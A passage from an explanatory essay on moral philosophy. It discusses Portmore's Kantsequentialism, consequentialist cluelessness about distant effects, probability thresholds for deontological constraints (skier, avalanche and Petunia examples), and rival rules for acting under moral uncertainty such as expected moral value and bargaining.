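Another case seems to favour an explanation that gives the agent some role. Joe has promised to help Mark, Bill and Frank move house, but he can only help either Mark or both Bill and Frank. It seems he should break his promise to Mark. But if David had made the promises to Bill and Frank, Joe should not break his promise to Mark so that David could keep his. Mark has the same status in both cases, so Portmore thinks the difference must come from Joe's special responsibility for his own promises. A deontologist could answer that Bill and Frank have claims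 against Joe only in the first case, which explains the difference without giving Joe any special concern for his own record of keeping promises.

Portmore's theory isn't absolutist. He thinks you should commit a murder if that is the only way to prevent hundreds of murders by other people, or dozens that you would otherwise commit yourself. He therefore rejects Kant's claim that nothing can be traded for a person, but keeps the claim that we owe persons respect.

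In the latest version, a book manuscript from December 2025, everyone must have four aims: to show respect for persons, to promote the general good, to give special weight to certain relationships, and to avoid risking disasters. People may also choose aims of their own, such as learning kung fu. An alternative rules out an act only if the alternative does better both by the required aims and by all the person's aims together. Suppose Ann can spend Saturday practising the piano or helping at a shelter. If helping does better by the required aims but practising does better by all her aims together, she may do either. This is a better basis for two rankings than multiplying her interests by ten, though someone still has to judge how much weight each aim has.

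Kantsequentialism is a good answer to the complaint about clean hands, because the surgeon's preference now depends on what he owes the young man. It is less clear that we need the preference at all. One reader of Portmore's post accepted that the theory was consequentialist but thought it only mimicked deontology, since Ross would say that we should keep a promise simply because we made it. Portmore argues that theorists who believe in side constraints already accept that we should care about keeping promises and saving lives, and that once we weigh these aims against each other, we don't need a separate list of forbidden acts. This argument has some force against Nozick. But Ross also weighs duties against each other, and Portmore does not claim to have refuted him on this point.

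The two views can conflict when what we ought to do differs from what we ought to want. Suppose a woman learns that her daughter has committed a serious crime, and we think both that she ought to turn her daughter in and that she ought to prefer the outcome in which she doesn't. Ross could accept both judgements, but Portmore would have to reject one.

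## What should someone do when the facts or the right theory are uncertain?

The surgeon in Transplant knows exactly what each choice will lead to, but real people can't foresee all the effects of an act, and they often can't be sure whether it would kill an innocent person or break a promise. They may also be unsure whether consequentialism or deontology is true.

Sometimes we can know what to do even when we don't know all the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses Frank Jackson's example of Jill, a doctor treating a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill can't tell which is which. She should prescribe drug A, even though she knows that one of the others would be better. Consequentialists who judge acts by their expected value can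 easily explain why. The choice is harder when we don't know the probabilities or how to use them.

### Can consequentialists ignore the distant future?

James Lenman argued in 2000 that consequentialists have almost no idea which acts are right. In *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, Shiller quotes Lenman's example of Richard, a bandit who raids a village in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC. On a whim, Richard spares a pregnant woman called Angie, who is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. If actual consequences determine rightness, perhaps he should not have spared her.

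Trivial acts can have effects on this scale too. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves imagines helping an old lady across the road. Helping her slightly changes when other people get home. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few seconds is enough to change which child they have. That child will affect which other people are born, and so on for thousands of years. These effects matter far more than the benefit to the old lady.

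The number of people affected by an act is likely to grow over time, although J. J. C. Smart thought that distant effects die away like ripples on a pond. We also can't expect the good and bad effects to cancel out. If each effect adds or subtracts one unit at random, the total will on average be about 8 units from zero after 100 effects, and about 80 units from zero after 10,000.

Shiller argues that distant effects may fade if enough events happen by chance. If we put the three of diamonds on top of a pack and then shuffle thoroughly, we are no more likely to draw it than any other card. Similarly, two thousand years of chance events may have made someone like Hitler about equally likely whether or not Richard spared Angie. But we don't know whether the world contains enough real chance for distant effects to fade in this way.

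The more common reply appeals to expected value. Greaves accepts that we can almost never tell which of two acts will *actually* have the better results. But if helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a tyrant, so might walking on, and we have no reason to think either more likely. These possibilities therefore don't affect which act has the higher expected value, and we can decide by the effects we can foresee.

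Lenman objects that this reply depends on a *principle of indifference*, which says that possibilities are equally probable if our evidence doesn't favour any of them. This principle can contradict itself. Suppose I am about to take a book from a shelf, and you know only that its cover is one of ten colours. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the probability of red is one half, but if they are the ten colours, it is one tenth. Greaves thinks we still need some version of the principle, or we could not criticise someone who was 90% confident, for no reason, that helping the old lady would produce the tyrant. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) argues that we can't defend the principle independently but can't do without it in practical reasoning either. If so, everyone who acts under uncertainty has this problem, not just consequentialists.

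The reply from expected value works only when our evidence is evenly balanced. Greaves contrasts such cases with *complex* cluelessness, in which we have evidence on both sides and don't know how to weigh it. Suppose a health programme will certainly do 1,000 units of good this year. It will also change the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this will help later generations and that it will harm them. Let the long-run effect be either a gain or a loss of a million units. The programme's expected value is then 1,000 if the probability of a gain is 0.5 but −1,000 if it is 0.499, and nobody can estimate such a probability to the nearest thousandth.

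Our evidence may support only a range of probabilities. If the probability of a gain is between 0.49 and 0.51, the programme's expected value is between −19,000 and 21,000. Some philosophers conclude that there is then no definite answer about whether to fund it. Others say that we may choose an act if it does better on any probability in the range, but this rule could permit almost everything. A third group advises caution about options with unclear probabilities, though doing nothing also has unclear effects on later generations.

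*Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) is more optimistic, arguing on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if we can't predict the effects of a single act. This may help rule-consequentialists in particular. But we learn which patterns work mainly from effects we can observe, which don't include effects a thousand years from now.

Greaves points out that any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences, so deontologists can't dismiss the problem. But it seems less damaging to them, because they can know that the surgeon must not kill the young man without knowing anything about the distant future, whereas act-consequentialists have only consequences to judge by.

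### How much risk of violating a constraint is too much?

Deontologists have a problem of their own, because almost any act *might* violate a constraint. If Ann drives Bob to the airport, there is a tiny chance that she will kill a pedestrian. Huemer argues that absolutists can treat such risks in only three ways. They could forbid every act that has any chance of violating a constraint, but then Ann may never drive, and perhaps may never do anything, since any act might break a promise she has forgotten. They could forbid only acts that are certain to violate a constraint, but then the constraint would hardly ever apply. Or they could set a limit, such as 5%, and forbid any act with a higher risk, however much good it would do. (This is a limit on probability, unlike the thresholds of harm that moderate deontologists accept.)

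Jackson and Michael Smith showed in 2006 why such a limit causes problems. In their example, two skiers are coming down a mountain by different routes, and each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier. Your moral theory permits killing someone who is trying to murder others, but absolutely forbids killing someone who endangers them by accident.

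Suppose each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. Each shot is within the 5% limit, but if you shoot both skiers, the chance that you kill at least one innocent person is 1 − 0.96 × 0.96 = 7.84%. So it seems that you may shoot either skier but not both.

Judging each shot separately would make what you may do depend on the number of bullets you use, which can hardly matter morally. If you were skilled enough to kill both skiers with one bullet, that single act would carry a 7.84% risk, so you would have to use two bullets instead.

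Another answer is to limit the total risk each person may take. Huemer objects that a jury that had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would then need stronger evidence than other juries to convict the next defendant. If we instead counted everyone's risks together, the courts could convict hardly anybody, since any large legal system is almost certain to punish some innocent people.

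In 2008, Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith that the limit should apply to each potential victim separately. Neither skier faces more than a 4% chance of being an innocent victim, so you may shoot both, with one bullet or two. This fits the idea that constraints protect individuals. But the original problem returns if two acts each carry a 4% risk of wronging the same person.

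Huemer also has a more serious objection. Suppose the limit is 10% and Joe can end a terrible war either by shooting one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or by letting a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. Each person in the ten cities has a 10% chance of dying, so the rule forbids shooting the man but permits destroying a city. A defender could add a limit on the total number of likely victims, but the proposal was meant to avoid such totals.

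### Weighing constraints by their probability

In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar thinks deontologists should weigh each moral reason in proportion to the probability that it applies, rather than set a limit. Suppose killing an innocent person is as bad as failing to save 100 people. A 4% risk of killing one then counts as much as failing to save four people, and since the shot would save ten, you may fire. If you shoot both skiers, the combined risk counts as much as failing to save eight people, but you would save twenty, so you may do that too, however many bullets you use.

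Lazar also objects to ignoring possibilities below some level of probability, because whether we may ignore one depends on how we describe it. Suppose a firefighter planning a controlled burn may ignore anything with a probability below 1%. "The wind will change" may be too probable to ignore, but we can divide it into many specific changes in the weather, each improbable enough to ignore.

Lazar still treats the reason not to kill as agent-relative, even though multiplying by probabilities may look like consequentialism. He also allows for options. On one version of his view, Ann may do less than the best if every better act would either impose an unreasonable expected burden on her or be better only because it benefited her.

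Absolutists can't give killing a finite weight and leave the value of saving lives unlimited, because saving enough lives would then outweigh it. In *Axiological absolutism and risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) argue that absolutists can still use expected utility theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their method is to cap the value of saving lives. Suppose that saving any number of lives is never worth more than 100 units, while killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. You may then never kill someone you know to be innocent, but to save enough people you may take an almost 10% risk of killing an innocent person. The drawback is that each additional life must eventually count for less, and it is hard to believe that saving Carol matters less because Ann and Bob are already safe.

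### Tarsney's argument for a limit of one half

In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney defends a limit without assigning exact weights to constraints. He relies on *stochastic dominance*. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. It seems irrational to choose a dominated option.

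Suppose you have tickets to a big game but may have promised to spend the afternoon helping Petunia paint her house. Apart from any promise, the game is worth 20 units to you and painting is worth 5. Tarsney represents an absolute duty by treating keeping a promise as better than any ordinary good and breaking one as worse than any ordinary harm. If there is a 50% chance that you promised, these are your chances of doing at least as well as each level:

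| Level of value | If you paint | If you go to the game |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 100% | 50% |
| 20 units | 50% | 50% |
| Keeping a promise | 50% | 0% |

Painting dominates, so you ought to paint. But painting no longer dominates if there is only a 49% chance that you promised, because the game then gives you a 51% chance of at least 20 units and painting gives you only a 49% chance. In this simple case, the threshold for the probability that you promised is exactly one half. It falls to 40% if there is a one in three chance that your team will lose and you will have a miserable afternoon.

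This argument at least explains where the limit comes from. But a limit of one half is far too high for serious constraints, since a judge should not punish someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney answers that avoiding dominated options is only a minimum requirement, and deontologists can add stricter ones. A 5% limit on killing would then need a different argument.

The argument also assumes that keeping a promise is better than any ordinary good. If keeping a promise were worth no more than an ordinary afternoon of painting, painting would not dominate unless you were certain that you had promised. It is hard to accept that refraining from killing is better than any ordinary good, because refraining from murder is not much of an achievement. Tarsney thinks we don't need such an assumption when we are uncertain enough about the value of other things.

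Tarsney answers the problem of the two skiers by saying that deontologists should judge one choice at a time. If you could have shot the skiers separately, killing both with one bullet counts as two choices, each with a 4% risk, and a 5% limit allows both. But if your only available shot would kill both, you face a single choice with a 7.84% risk, which the limit forbids. Tarsney admits that this difference is very counterintuitive, but argues that absolutists can't avoid saying something equally strange.

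To show this, he starts with someone who runs a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. If that is permissible, a thousand people may each do the same. It then seems that one person may do it a thousand times, or take all thousand risks at once by pressing a single button. The chance of killing at least one innocent person is now about 99.996%. This differs only slightly from killing ten people we know to be innocent to save 10,000. Absolutists have to reject one of these steps, and rejecting any of them looks arbitrary. Moderate deontologists can accept the conclusion, so this is a strong argument for preferring their view.

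### Three rules for someone who doubts every theory

People can be uncertain about morality even when they know all the facts. In another of Tarsney's examples, you did promise to help Petunia, but you were in hospital on a strong painkiller at the time. You may not know whether such a promise is binding.

Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, think doubts about basic moral principles make no difference to what we ought to do. Harman argues that if they did, ignorance of those principles would excuse wrongdoing. But someone who doesn't know which principles are true can't simply decide to follow the true ones, so other philosophers have looked for rules that take account of how probable each moral theory is.

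Suppose Ann is 60% confident in act-consequentialism and 40% confident in a deontological theory. She has promised to spend Saturday helping Bob move house, but she could do more good by working at a shelter. She could also carry Bob's heaviest furniture in the morning and spend the rest of the day at the shelter. If each theory gives its best option 1 and its worst option 0, the scores might be:

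| | Act-consequentialism (60%) | Deontology (40%) | Expected moral value | Bargaining score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter all day | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Some of each | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Bob all day | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

If Ann follows the most probable theory, she will spend all day at the shelter. If she maximizes expected moral value, she will multiply each theory's score for an option by her confidence in that theory, add the results, and choose the option with the highest total, which is to do some of each activity.

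*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt 2019) explores a third rule, which treats the theories like people negotiating a deal. We first decide what each theory would get without a deal, which is 0 here. We then raise each theory's gain to the power of Ann's confidence in it and multiply the results. Doing some of each scores 0.7^0.6 × 0.7^0.4 = 0.7. The other two options score 0 because, under each, one theory gains nothing. Bargaining therefore also favours the compromise. Like Jill, Ann would knowingly choose an option that isn't the best, since neither theory ranks the compromise first.

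Following the most probable theory has two serious faults. It ignores how much is at stake, so Ann would have to follow a theory she was 51% sure of even if the act would be an atrocity under the other theory. What she should do also depends on how we count theories. Suppose Ann's 60% is divided equally between a version of act-consequentialism on which only pleasure matters and one on which only satisfied preferences matter. Deontology, at 40%, is now the most probable theory, so she must help Bob all day, though she is no more confident in deontology than before.

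### When a small chance of a serious wrong decides everything

Maximizing expected moral value takes account of the stakes, but it can give an unlikely theory too much influence. In a blog post, Pruss imagines that violating a constraint is worse than a million deaths. You can save 10,000 people by doing something that is very probably permissible, but a few morally sensitive people think it violates a constraint, and you give their view a 1% chance of being right. Since 1% of more than a million deaths is more than 10,000, maximizing expected moral value requires you to let the 10,000 die. If violating the constraint were infinitely bad, even a one in a billion chance that they were right would require the same.

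One could reply that a million deaths are less than a hundred times as bad as 10,000. Pruss therefore adds a case in which a bomb has a 1% chance of exploding and killing a million people, and disarming it has an independent 1% chance of violating a constraint. It seems that you should disarm it, even though the two risks are equally probable and the violation would be worse than the deaths. Pruss suggests that violating a constraint is wrong because the violator sets their will against a basic good, such as an innocent person's life, and that someone who takes a very small risk isn't doing this.

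Moderate deontologists have an easier answer. If violating the constraint is only as bad as 1,000 deaths, a 1% chance of violating it is only as bad as ten deaths, so you should save the 10,000 people. Pruss's examples are mainly a problem for people who think constraints are absolute or nearly so.

But it is hard to see what could make any particular weight correct for comparing one theory with another. In Ann's case, we gave both theories the same scale. If a broken promise matters a hundred times as much on the deontological theory as we assumed, we should multiply all of that theory's scores by 100. The expected values become 0.6 for the shelter, 28.42 for the compromise and 40 for helping Bob, so she should help Bob all day.

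Philosophers have proposed several ways to find a common scale:

- *Shared values.* If one theory values only welfare and another values welfare and beauty, we can assume that a unit of welfare is worth the same on both. This doesn't help us compare a utilitarian with Kant.
- *Equal influence.* Ted Lockhart suggested making the gap between the best and worst available options the same size for every theory, as we did for Ann. But then a choice that one theory considers trivial matters as much on that theory as a choice between life and death does on another. A later proposal equalises how widely each theory's scores vary across *all* possible options, but there are infinitely many of these and no obvious way to count them.
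- *A universal scale.* Perhaps every theory measures the same thing, the strength of our moral reasons. But Kant classified acts as permissible or forbidden, and never said that murder is ten times as wrong as lying.

### Does bargaining avoid the problem?

Bargaining doesn't need a common scale. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by 100 multiplies every bargaining score by the same factor, so the ranking of Ann's options doesn't change. For the same reason, the weighty constraint in Pruss's example can't dominate the decision.

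Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, defend a version of this approach. They begin with donors who divide their money between charities in proportion to their confidence in different moral theories. This often seems sensible, but it fails when a donor is torn between a theory on which more births make the world better and one on which they make it worse. If she gives half her money to a fertility programme and half to a contraception programme, the effects cancel out. On both theories, bed nets against malaria would be better than nothing, so representatives of the two theories who could bargain would agree to spend all the money on nets.

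Maximizing expected moral value can give the same advice here, if we assume that the theories' judgements about births are equally strong. Either programme's benefit according to one theory then cancels its harm according to the other, so bed nets have the highest expected value. But Kaczmarek and colleagues doubt that we should treat moral uncertainty like a gamble, because rival moral theories may have no common measure like the dollars used in a casino.

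One problem with bargaining is that it ignores differences of scale, even when far more really is at stake according to one theory. Another is that the result depends on what happens if there is no deal. If Ann would otherwise spend all day with Bob, no change would be an improvement according to the deontological theory, so she must help him all day.

The rule has even stranger results when there are only two options and no compromise between them. If we may choose by lottery, and each theory would get its worst option without a deal, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that under the rule we should follow each theory with a probability equal to our confidence in it. In Pruss's first example, we would save the 10,000 people with a probability of 99% and otherwise let them die. It is hard to see why a conscientious person should leave that to a lottery. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively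 prefer at least one version of maximizing expected moral value.

Someone who can't decide between these rules seems to need a further rule to choose among them, and may be unsure about that one too. Weatherson thinks this regress defeats the whole project. Andrew Sepielli answers that it may still be better to take account of more of our uncertainty, even if we can never take account of all of it. That seems reasonable in Ann's original case, where expected moral value and bargaining both lead to the compromise, so she can choose it without deciding which rule is correct.
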